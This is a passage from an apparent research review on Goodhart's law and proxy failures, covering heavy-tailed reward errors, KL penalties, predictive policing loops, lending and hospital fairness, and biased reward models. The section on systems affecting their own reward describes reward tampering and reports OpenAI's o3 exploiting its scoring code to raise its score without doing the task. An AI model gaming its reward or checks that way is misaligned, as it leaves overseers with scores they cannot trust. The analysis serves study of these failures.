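| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

On average, the option with the highest score is worse than its score suggests and worse than the best option available, but a wider search still finds better options. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this outcome benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. The correlation between U and V among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, but the average true value of those top scorers keeps rising.

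They also let V and e be correlated, as long as both stay normal. If V and e have mean zero, the average true value at a score of u is

u × [Var(V) + Cov(V, e)] / Var(U).

The numerator is the covariance between V and U. With normal variables, selecting for high scores can therefore do harm only if the proxy was negatively related to the target from the start, which an ordinary correlation check would reveal. For a proxy to look good at first and do harm later, its errors must be non-normal.

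The hospital avoids most of the loss from noise because it ranks patients by predicted cost, and the prediction averages out the luck in individual bills. Averaging doesn't remove the part of the error that differs by group, and stricter selection increases the effect of that part. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same normal distribution of illness with variance 1, and bills understate the illness of everyone in group A by 0.5. If the hospital takes half of all patients, 40% of those selected come from group A. If it takes the top 3%, about 24% do, and if it takes the top 0.1%, about 15% do. The error for each patient is the same in all three cases. So the strength of selection affects fairness even when nobody produces new options.

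### When the largest errors are not very rare

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential curve as t grows. The usual example is a power law, such as when the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³.

An example shows why the tail matters. To score above 5, an excellent option with V = 1 needs an error above 4, while a useless one with V = 0 needs an error above 5. With standard normal errors, the excellent option is about 110 times as likely to score that high. With the power law, it is only about twice as likely, and at a threshold of 100 it is only about 3% more likely. Under the power law, a very high score is therefore nearly all error and gives almost no information about quality.

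El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out several such cases in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a case in which the size of the error depends on the true value.

| Error | Average true value as the threshold on U rises |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of a normal V | Keeps rising |
| Exponential, independent of V, with V between 0 and 1 | Rises, then levels off |
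| Power law, independent of V, with V between 0 and 1 | Rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
| Power law, with larger errors on worse options | Eventually falls to the lowest possible value |

In one version of the last case, V averages 1 across all options, but the one option in 100 with an error above 10 has an average true value of only 0.01. Selecting for high scores therefore picks the worst options. Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that, in this family of examples, the decline is faster when the error has a somewhat lighter tail. How error and value are related can thus matter as much as how heavy the tail is.

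El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule about selectivity from their results for heavy-tailed errors. They suggest selecting no fewer than the top 14% of options, even when the proxy and the target have a correlation of 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from particular distributions, so it shouldn't be applied to every proxy, but it shows that a high correlation is weak evidence that a proxy is reliable at the extremes.

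They also construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of V, yet selecting for high scores drives the average true value down without limit. This happens because the errors have the heaviest tails for the worst options, so those options get the most extreme scores. A developer who measured only the average and variance of the errors would not detect the problem.

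### A penalty that huge rewards can get around

The usual penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy is meant to keep the policy among answers on which the reward is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail to do so when rewards have a heavy tail. In that case, for any target reward and any limit on the divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

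The construction makes a few answers with enormous rewards slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy, which makes the average reward 1.5. The table shows two ways to raise that average by about 15.

| Rewards made more common | Old probability | New probability | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
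| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The second policy behaves like the reference policy 99,999 times out of 100,000, so the KL penalty is tiny. If rewards were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.0003 would allow the average reward to rise by only about 0.02 standard deviations. Here the measured reward rises hugely, but true quality barely changes, provided that quality itself has a light tail.

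The last column shows why this theorem doesn't contradict the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues proved with the χ² divergence. That measure squares the new probabilities before dividing by the old ones, so it rises sharply when a policy makes very rare answers much more common.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will find them. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, which might still improve quality. They also scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts with two open reward models, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. When they searched for high-scoring text, they found none that would be useful for a cheating policy. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would have raised the reward by less than 0.03 while producing a divergence of about 13. However, a search can cover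 only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

### Quality can fall without heavy tails

If light-tailed errors were also independent of quality, more optimisation would keep improving quality. Experiments on overoptimisation found the opposite. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, and they give a small example of how that could work. In it, quality, V, is normally distributed with variance 1. Mediocre options, with V between −1 and 1, have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The average error is zero at every value of V.

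An option that scores above 5 is then more than 10,000 times as likely to be a mediocre one with a lucky error as a truly excellent one. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the options above it approaches 1, although much better options exist. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the options with very high scores tend to be the best of the mediocre ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who audits a reward by its average error, because the reward would pass the audit at every level of quality.

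In recent experiments, searching for high scores has sometimes lowered quality and sometimes failed to improve it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested best-of-n sampling with two kinds of verifier. With a learned verifier, the true reward peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the verifier's scores kept rising. With a verifier that relied on execution, the true reward rose steadily to 0.83. Since the same kind of search helped when the verifier was sound, the number of candidates was not in itself the problem.

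*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero, neither improving nor worsening much. The model kept increasing the rewarded features until its answers reached the length limit.

### Proxies that leave something out

So far the error has been a random quantity attached to each option. A proxy can also mislead by leaving something out, even if it is accurate about everything it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a world where several features matter, the proxy counts only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs.

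They show that if optimisation settles on a final state, every feature omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could still raise the proxy by lowering an omitted feature slightly and using the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, so true value is highest, at 20, when each quantity is 5. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, weighted equally, and no quantity can fall below zero. The proxy is then highest when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and variety and well-being are zero, which gives a true value of about 14.1. A service that started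 out well balanced could easily lose value by maximizing this proxy.

Neth asks when this process makes things worse than they were at the start, and uses an example with two features, x and y. True value is V = x + y and the proxy is U = x, so e = −y. Neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The highest possible x is about 4.25, reached when y is zero, so V ends at about 4.25 wherever the process starts. The middle column of the table assumes that the system uses up spare resources before it cuts y.

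| Starting point (x, y) | V at the start | Highest V on the way | V at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

Optimising the proxy from (3, 3) leads to a worse outcome than doing nothing. Optimising it from (2, 2) leads to a slightly better outcome than doing nothing, although stopping earlier would have been better still.

The second row matters because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state a general condition, compactness, under which overoptimisation can cause an arbitrarily large loss of true value. Compactness means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Neth's example satisfies compactness, yet value rises from (2, 2), because the theorem also needs some omitted feature to be able to fall low enough, and y can't go below zero in the example. Neth also objects that compactness excludes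 any true target with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can fail in such cases too.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if no ideal state has every omitted feature at its minimum. Maximising the proxy then always misses the ideal, here by 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now. Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3).

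Neth's conditions are more useful than compactness because people can at least debate whether they hold in a particular case. A developer could ask whether today's model has a quality that the reward ignores but that would be too valuable to lose completely. The conditions can't be used to predict how soon the decline begins, since the theorem concerns only the state that optimisation finally reaches.

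A ranking can't create this trade-off, because a hospital that ranks patients by x and ignores y can pick someone with a low y only if that person is already on the list. The model therefore describes misspecified rewards much better than biased labels.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximising a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. An agent that acts at random on the software of an energy grid will probably never get a change accepted, but a highly capable one can reach outcomes that its designers never considered. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

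The argument depends on pursuing an arbitrary goal very competently being much worse than acting without information. Acting without information leaves the world roughly as it is, but competently pursuing an arbitrary goal ruins it, because most outcomes a capable agent could bring about are nearly worthless. In a hospital ranking the two are equivalent, because ranking patients by an arbitrary number, such as the last digit of their phone number, amounts to choosing them at random.

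### Patrols that produce their own data

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send officers, and the crimes those officers discover become new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn that contains balls of two colours, one colour for each of two areas in a city. Each day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the area with that colour and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

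Suppose a visit has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. A sensible split would send the officer to B about 52% of the time. In the model, B's share of visits is instead certain to approach 100%. If the two chances are equal, the shares settle at a random split that depends on the starting records, and the police never learn that the areas are alike.

This happens even though the officer records every discovery correctly. Let V be an area's crime rate and p the share of days the officer spends there. The average number of crimes recorded per day is U = pV, so

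e = U − V = −(1 − p)V.

The error e depends on the policy p even when the true crime rate is fixed, so it is differential measurement error with respect to the policy. An auditor who measured e under last year's patrols would not know e under this year's. Ensign and colleagues show that the model can learn the true rates if discoveries are discarded in proportion to how often the police visit an area, which confirms that the visits cause the problem.

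In a simulation that started with data from Oakland, patrols moved towards all going to the busier of two areas, though the simulation's crime rates justified sending only 56.7% of them there. Including crimes reported by residents reduces this error, because those reports don't depend on where patrols go. If reported crimes and crimes found by patrols get equal weight, the formula for the urn model without decay gives the busier area a share of about 60%. That is close to 56.7%, but the calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate.

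These results come from mathematics and simulation. The loop does not necessarily make an existing racial disparity worse. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols with data from Baltimore. Predictive policing and simpler "hot-spot" methods both produced feedback loops, but patrols concentrated mostly in white neighbourhoods, especially downtown. Predictive policing amplified bias faster than the hot-spot methods, yet it was fairer and more accurate on average. Pagan (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, also finds that feedback can preserve, strengthen or reduce a bias, depending on the type of feedback.

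### Lenders, applicants and moving targets

A lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them loans. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how this can mislead a model that is retrained on the results of its own decisions. In the paper's example, everyone would repay, but 90% of people have one value of a trait and 10% have the other. The model can either favour the rarer value or ignore the trait, and with complete data it would learn to ignore it. Once the model gives the rarer value any weight, it accepts only people who have it. Those people all repay, so retraining raises the weight as far as the model allows, even if nobody changes their behaviour.

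People often change in response to a model, and performative prediction is the study of models that alter the population they predict. Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish loan applicants who manipulate their records without becoming more likely to repay from applicants whose finances really improve. Suppose the credit score is the proxy U, and creditworthiness V is on the same scale. An applicant who finds a trick that adds 20 points raises both U and e by 20 without changing V. An applicant who pays off debts may raise U and V by the same amount, leaving e unchanged.

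Tricks also take money, time or advice, and some groups have less of these. If one group can raise its scores more easily than another, a score that was equally accurate for both becomes biased once the lender starts using it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cites research showing that a model trained to be fair can become unfair once it changes the population. It also discusses a model of lending in which measures meant to help a disadvantaged group change its credit scores in ways that harm it in the long term.

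Retraining on fresh data doesn't reliably fix this. If people react mildly enough to changes in the model, and the lender can see everyone's outcomes, repeated retraining settles on a "stable" model, which is the best fit to the population it helped create. But another model might create a better population, so confirmation by new data is weaker evidence for the stable model than it seems.

Policies can also change V for the better. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) discusses work in which decisions shift how common the outcome is in each group. The usual conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable predictions disappears if the outcome becomes equally common in every group. But using incentives to achieve this may mean treating the groups differently, which raises its own fairness questions.

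### Systems that affect their own reward

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term *metric manipulation* for changing the measurement and nothing else. Their example is a teacher who changes students' grades. When an AI agent does this to its own reward signal, researchers call it reward tampering or wireheading.

Suppose a system can set its recorded reward to the maximum, M, whatever it does. Then U = M and

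e = M − V.

The worst behaviour now has the largest error. All policies that include the tampering get the same reward, so training on that reward does not favour a good one. In some runs, OpenAI's o3 came close to this by exploiting its scoring code to raise its score instead of doing the task.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that reality is the only reward function a system can't game. That may be true of the outcomes themselves, but training uses a record of them. The predictive policing model used correctly recorded, real crimes but still went wrong because the policy determined which crimes entered the record.

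A system can also raise its reward by changing the people who give it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose taste drifts towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure used to choose the algorithm accurately reflects the user's original taste but underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the true goal, when another setting would have scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say such a simple simulation isn't compelling evidence about real platforms. It does show that a test on users whose tastes never change can miss the problem.

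The hospital may have a mild version of the same loop. If closer supervision in the care programme leads to more spending, as Guerdan, Coston and colleagues suspect, a score retrained on the new bills will tend to favour patients already in it. The label would then have one error that depends on race and another that depends on the policy. A language model trained on a fixed reward model has no such loop until its developers collect new ratings, perhaps from people whose tastes the model has already changed.

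## What does the shared account leave out?

The shared account, U = V + e, attributes failures to the gap e between a proxy U and its true target V. It leaves out models that fail without any such gap. It also leaves out who is harmed, since the same total error can hurt quite different people. And it requires a true target, though in some cases V may not exist.

### When the label is right and the choice is still wrong

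A hospital could record illness perfectly and still choose its patients unfairly. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two equally large groups are ill. In group A, the hospital can use the available facts to identify a fifth of the people as having a 50% risk, and everyone else is healthy. In group B, the same facts don't distinguish between people, so everyone gets a risk score of 10%. The scores are calibrated in both groups. But if the hospital has places for a tenth of all the people and gives them to those with the highest scores, every place goes to group A.

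When a model lacks relevant facts, its scores can also be wrong for a whole group. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, predicted diabetes using a US survey that included blood tests, so the label was reliable. Screening is worthwhile for a typical patient whose risk is above 1.5%. A model that used only age and body mass index put a 30-year-old Asian patient's risk at about 1.15%, although the rate among similar patients was close to 2%. It put a 40-year-old white patient's risk at 1.9%, when the actual rate was 1.3%. Screening decisions based on this model would have left out nearly 14% of all Asian patients although they stood to benefit, and included about 9% of white patients although screening was not worthwhile for them. Adding race and ethnicity to the model removed these systematic errors.

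Even accurate risks can lead to bad decisions if everyone faces the same cut-off. Screening pays when

risk × benefit of catching the disease > cost of the test.

If catching a case is worth 100 units and the test costs 1.5, the right risk cut-off for testing is 1.5%. For someone who loses a day's wages to attend, the cost might be 3 and the right cut-off 3%. A clinic that applies 1.5% to everyone will screen some of these people even though the cost exceeds the expected benefit.

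Need can also differ from benefit, as the care programme in Washington State showed. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a student who will probably drop out because the family is moving to another city. The prediction may be right, but extra tutoring won't help. The paper also describes a model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of returning to hospital. The records were accurate, and the risk was low because doctors sent these patients to intensive care. A hospital that treated them as low-priority would have withdrawn the care that kept them well.

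A defender of the shared account can reply that these are learning and decision gaps, which the account already separates from the measurement gap. That seems right, but it means the account covers only part of what goes wrong. A more ambitious defender could redefine V as the benefit of care, so that illness becomes a proxy with its own error. This is reasonable when illness and benefit are different quantities, but it doesn't help with group B, whose facts would be just as useless for predicting benefit. And if people redefine V after every failure, the account can't be wrong about anything, which would make it useless.

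### A wrong goal learned from correct rewards

AI researchers make a similar distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification" for a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, and "goal misgeneralisation" for a model that learns the wrong general rule from its training. In the standard example of misgeneralisation, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a similar result with Gopher, a language model that had learned to ask for missing values before evaluating an expression. It still asked a question when no values were missing.

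Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that ordinary training can accept a policy like this. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes and that the most reward a maze can give is 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner then gets at most 0.01 less reward on average than the best policy, so training that stops at any policy within 0.01 of the best may stop at this one. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of later mazes, and going to the corner loses more than 0.8 in each of those, the mouse loses more than 0.72 on average, although every reward it received was correct.

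The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible policy would prevent it. That guarantee assumes nearly perfect training and a reward that is still correct in the unusual mazes. In experiments, current versions of the method did better than ordinary training but sometimes failed.

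Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, treat the two problems separately and then suggest how to join them. They reject the "objective satisfaction assumption" that training produces a model that satisfies its stated objective. Training may fall short because the model cannot represent the best solution, the search stops too early, or the training data are too limited. Limited data differ from the other two causes because they change the objective. For example, a finite set of training mazes specifies success only in mazes like those. They therefore say that this estimation error can be seen as a second source of misspecification, to which the mathematics of Goodhart's law also applies.

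This is a good reply, but it changes what e means. Many goals besides "go to the corner" agree with the rewards in the training mazes. Which one the mouse ends up with depends on how it learns, so auditing the reward wouldn't reveal the error. A developer can tell the two problems apart by asking what reward the bad behaviour would have earned in training. A better reward might reduce flattery, because flattering answers earn a high score, but it wouldn't help with the mouse, which would already earn nothing for standing in an empty corner.

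Risk scores have the same weakness, and it isn't a proxy failure in either field. Wang and colleagues describe a pre-trial tool, the Public Safety Assessment, whose developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases, so its risk thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people.

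### Equal losses, different losers

Regret is the total value lost, regardless of who loses it. Suppose a hospital has four places and two groups of four patients, with the same illnesses in each group. One proxy understates the illness of everyone in group A by 4 points. Another understates the illness of the sickest patient in each group by 4 points, perhaps because those patients are too ill to travel to appointments.

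| Proxy | Scores in group A | Scores in group B | Who gets a place | Total illness treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 7, 6, 5, 4 | The two sickest in each group | 26 |
| Understates all of group A | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 7, 6, 5, 4 | Everyone in group B | 22 |
| Understates the sickest in each group | 3, 6, 5, 4 | 3, 6, 5, 4 | The second and third sickest in each group | 22 |

Both faulty proxies have a regret of 4. One shuts out group A completely, while the other treats the two groups identically. (It is hard on the sickest patients, so someone who compared people by severity would call it unfair too.)

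*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an even simpler example for language models. Half of the users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the other way round. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the average value is 0.5 whether it always gives the first answer, always gives the second or alternates. A developer who looked only at the average would have no reason to prefer alternating to ignoring half of the users.

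Economists have replied by including fairness in the objective. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) models a planner who cares about equity between groups as well as efficiency. They prove that her concern for equity should not change how she trains the prediction model, even if the recorded outcome is biased against one group. She should get the most accurate predictions she can and then adjust the decision rule, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group.

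In the table, a planner who knew that the proxy understated group A could take the top two patients from each group and treat 26 points of illness. With the other faulty proxy, the same rule would still treat 22 points, because that proxy's errors change the order within each group. So the reply works best when the label ranks people correctly within groups. Rambachan and colleagues also say the planner should use every predictive fact, which is hard to reconcile with the neighbourhood example, where an extra fact made predictions of behaviour worse. The planner could avoid that only if she knew a lot about the label's error.

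Including fairness in V creates another problem. An even split of places between groups is a property of the whole list of selected patients, so it can't be the V of any one patient. Subtracting each patient's true value from their score therefore no longer measures everything that matters.

Somebody also has to decide how much efficiency to give up for equity. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a programme that pays for rides to court so that people don't go to jail for missing a hearing. Black residents lived further from the courthouse, so their rides were more expensive. With a fixed budget, the most efficient policy got 730 more people to court and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Splitting the rides equally reduced that to 710 more people. The simulation assumed that the planner knew each person's chance of turning up, so proxy error did not cause this trade-off. Of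 144 Americans surveyed, only 19% chose the most efficient policy. An equal split was the most popular choice, but many people wanted some other balance.

### Reward models whose errors fall on particular groups

The people harmed by a bad reward are often members of a particular group. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. It used published rules to translate 1,843 prompts from mainstream English, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. All 17 models scored the preferred answer higher less often after translation. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. When a user asked in mainstream English for a partner's phone PIN, one model scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN away,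 but it reversed that ranking after translation.

Their evidence that the models score the dialect itself lower is less consistent. All 17 gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals, but reviewers had rated the naturalness of similar rule-based translations at only about 3 out of 5, so some models may have been penalizing unnatural writing. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models scored the mainstream English version higher and nine scored the African American Language version higher. That test was also flawed, because the models had to score each text without a prompt.

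*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores that eight reward models gave to abstracts of scientific papers from eight fields. For every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different average scores. Song and colleagues treat the fields as social groups and assume that the abstracts are equally good in each. Academic field is a weak stand-in for race or class, and a difference in scores between economics and physics abstracts may have little to do with how a model treats economists.

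The two failures overlap most clearly in image generators. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that score pictures for quality or for how well they match a description. The researchers compared pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown, and found that each reward model consistently favoured some groups. To raise the reward, they then repeatedly adjusted the random noise from which an image generator starts.

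With the reward model PickScore, this raised the share of pictures a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. With two other reward models, ImageReward and HPS, it changed more than 80% of pictures of Black people into pictures that software classified as showing white people, although the descriptions didn't mention race.

Here e depends on the group, as it did in the hospital case, and searching for high scores turns a difference in scores into a change in the pictures people see. An auditor from either field would have found a problem. The experiment altered pictures one at a time, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be if the generator were trained on these rewards. The software that classified race may also have made mistakes.

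### One reward for people who disagree

A reward model can treat people badly even if every rater reports their preferences honestly. Suppose 60% of users get a value of 0.6 from answer x and 0.3 from answer y, while the other 40% get 0 from x and 1 from y. On average, y is worth 0.58 and x is worth 0.36. But a comparison records which answer a person picked, not how much more they valued it. If people fairly consistently pick the answer they value more, x wins about 57% of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on them gives x the higher score.

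Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that this kind of training serves a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. They define *distortion* as the best possible average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. In the example above the ratio is 0.58 / 0.36, or about 1.6. Let β measure how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

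(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

where e is the mathematical constant, not the proxy error. At β = 10, roughly the value behind the 57%, this is about 5. Some populations would therefore get only a fifth of the average value they could have had. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can do far worse: when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, its distortion can grow exponentially with β.

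A defender could treat average value as V, in which case distortion is regret expressed as a ratio. That covers the average user but leaves out how each group fares. In the example, choosing x gives each majority user 0.3 more and each minority user 1 less. Brodkey and colleagues therefore bound the distortion separately for each group, using a policy that knows which groups a user belongs to. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that served everyone the same mix. Coffee is an easy case, since users may not want a chatbot to sort them into groups when the subject is religion or politics.

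Developers often settle disagreements about whether content is harmful by majority vote. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled the safety judgements of different demographic groups and found that most groups considered some items unsafe even though the majority had labelled them safe. A model trained on the majority labels wouldn't learn about these disagreements. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority voting typically favours a Western, white, male perspective.

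It is uncertain how much of this carries over to reward models. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that majority labels made models overconfident about posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. The paper suggests that reward models may have the same problem, but only as a hypothesis, because its evidence comes from one dataset and one family of models. It also notes that a rater outvoted by two others may simply have misread the post.

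### Measuring something nobody can observe

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use an idea from the social sciences to explain why V is hard to measure. Need, risk and teaching quality are *constructs*, abstractions that nobody can observe directly. Researchers infer them from what they can observe, using a measurement model that links the two. A related paper, *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021), describes a proxy as a special case of such a model and gives past salary as an example of a poor measure of an employee's quality.

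Some constructs are also *contested*, meaning people have different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what they are. Jacobs and Wallach put fairness in this category and say patient benefit may belong there too. They regard most of their other examples as relatively uncontested. This understates how contested the risk of reoffending is, given that people disagree about whether minor offences should count.

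Jacobs and Wallach judge a measurement by its reliability and its validity. A reliable measure gives similar results when the thing being measured hasn't changed. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which suggests that the score was measuring something other than effectiveness. Validity has several parts. The hospital entries below mostly follow Jacobs and Wallach, and the entries for answers extend the same tests to reward models.

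| Test of validity | Cost as a measure of need | Reward as a measure of an answer's quality |
|---|---|---|
| Face: do the results look plausible? | Sicker people usually cost more | Better answers usually score higher |
| Content: does it capture the whole construct and nothing else? | Cost also depends on access to care | Scores may also depend on length or confidence |
| Convergent: does it agree with measures already known to be good? | Compare it with blood tests | Compare it with expert grades |
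| Discriminant: does it pick up something unrelated? | Only 18% of selected patients were Black, despite large racial disparities in health | Scores may change with dialect |
| Predictive: does it predict related facts that weren't used to build it? | Patients with equal predicted costs had unequal health | Check whether users could act on the answer |
| Hypothesis: does it support what people already know about the construct? | Check whether it rises with age | Check whether trained experts score higher than novices |
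| Consequential: what happens when people use it? | Black patients miss out on care | Models may learn to flatter |

Agreement between two measures is reassuring only if one of them has already passed other tests. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS would probably agree with any other score based on arrests. Similarly, two reward models trained on ratings from similar people would tend to give flattery similar scores.

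For some preferences no V exists. Suppose three users rank three answers as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. No set of numbers can put a above b, b above c and c above a. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would give all three answers the same score, although none of the users ranks them equally. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar objection to reward models, that they have to merge the incompatible values of many raters into one signal. Maier and colleagues doubt that even one person has a coherent V, because experiments find systematic inconsistencies in how people choose.

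A defender of the shared account can name an aim, calculate the error relative to it, and check whether the conclusion changes under other reasonable aims, even if no single V is accepted by everyone. The hospital study's conclusion holds up well because the researchers found the same disparity with several measures of health. In the insulin simulation, the conclusion depends on the aim. The two teams that used it chose opposite targets, so a policy that one team counted as hacking could be an improvement for the other.

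### Unbiased labels and deserved decisions

Two proposals from 2026 define V as the label an unbiased world would have produced. *Fair Learning with Biased Labels* assumes that labels start out fair and that noise that differs between groups then corrupts some of them. It calls this assumption an explicit "worldview" and trains models to do well on the fair labels that might lie behind the recorded ones.

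Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, aim to predict the *desert decision*, which is the decision each person deserves given their actions, efforts or abilities. A bank's recorded loan decisions are then a proxy for the decisions its applicants deserved, and unfairness is the share of cases where the two differ.

Nobody can observe a deserved decision, so the method assumes that people with the same relevant facts, such as income and past missed payments, are equally likely to deserve a loan whatever their race or sex. It also assumes that unfairness runs in only one direction. The bank may refuse deserving applicants from the disadvantaged group and accept undeserving ones from the advantaged group, but never the reverse.

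Suppose that among applicants with the same finances, the bank accepts 30% of the disadvantaged group and 40% of the advantaged group. Under these assumptions, the share who deserve a loan must be between 30% and 40%. If it is 40%, the whole gap is discrimination against the disadvantaged group, and if it is 30%, the whole gap is favouritism towards the advantaged group. Zhang and colleagues narrow this range using an additional fact about applicants that helps to predict who deserves a loan but doesn't affect how unfairly the bank behaves. But if the bank were too generous to both groups, the true share might be 20%, which the method would rule out.

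A bigger problem is that choosing which facts are relevant is a moral decision. If discrimination at work has lowered someone's income, a rule that treats income as a fair basis for lending implies that the person deserves to be refused. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that treating people with the same facts equally isn't enough to define desert, since tossing a coin would also do that. They test how sensitive their results are to the assumptions, but such a test can't determine what people deserve. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes about values should be conducted openly as such, because expressing them in mathematics makes them harder for the people most affected to follow. An analyst who simply predicts the bank's past decisions also takes a moral position but usually doesn't mention it, whereas both 2026 proposals, to their credit, state their assumptions where critics can see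 them.

### When the objective itself is unjust

Wang and colleagues doubt that better targets would fix many of these systems. They examine what they call predictive optimisation, the use of machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them. They identified 47 possible examples from 387 articles, papers and other documents, and studied eight in detail, including tools for hiring, lending and child welfare. They found at least partial evidence for each of their seven objections in all eight. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before using it.

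One objection is that the developer's goal may differ from society's. For example, police may want to issue as many speeding tickets as possible, while the public wants safer roads. A second objection is that focusing on prediction narrows the choice of policies. It is easier to predict who will miss a court date and lock them up than to work out what would help them attend, so helping them gets less attention.

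In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, the economist Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of fairness take the decision-maker's objective as given. In one of his examples, a company promotes the employees it expects to contribute most to profits. Its algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives. If these predictions are correct and V is profit, there is no error and no regret. The algorithm isn't biased by the usual tests, because under those tests, bias means treating a group worse than profit alone would justify.

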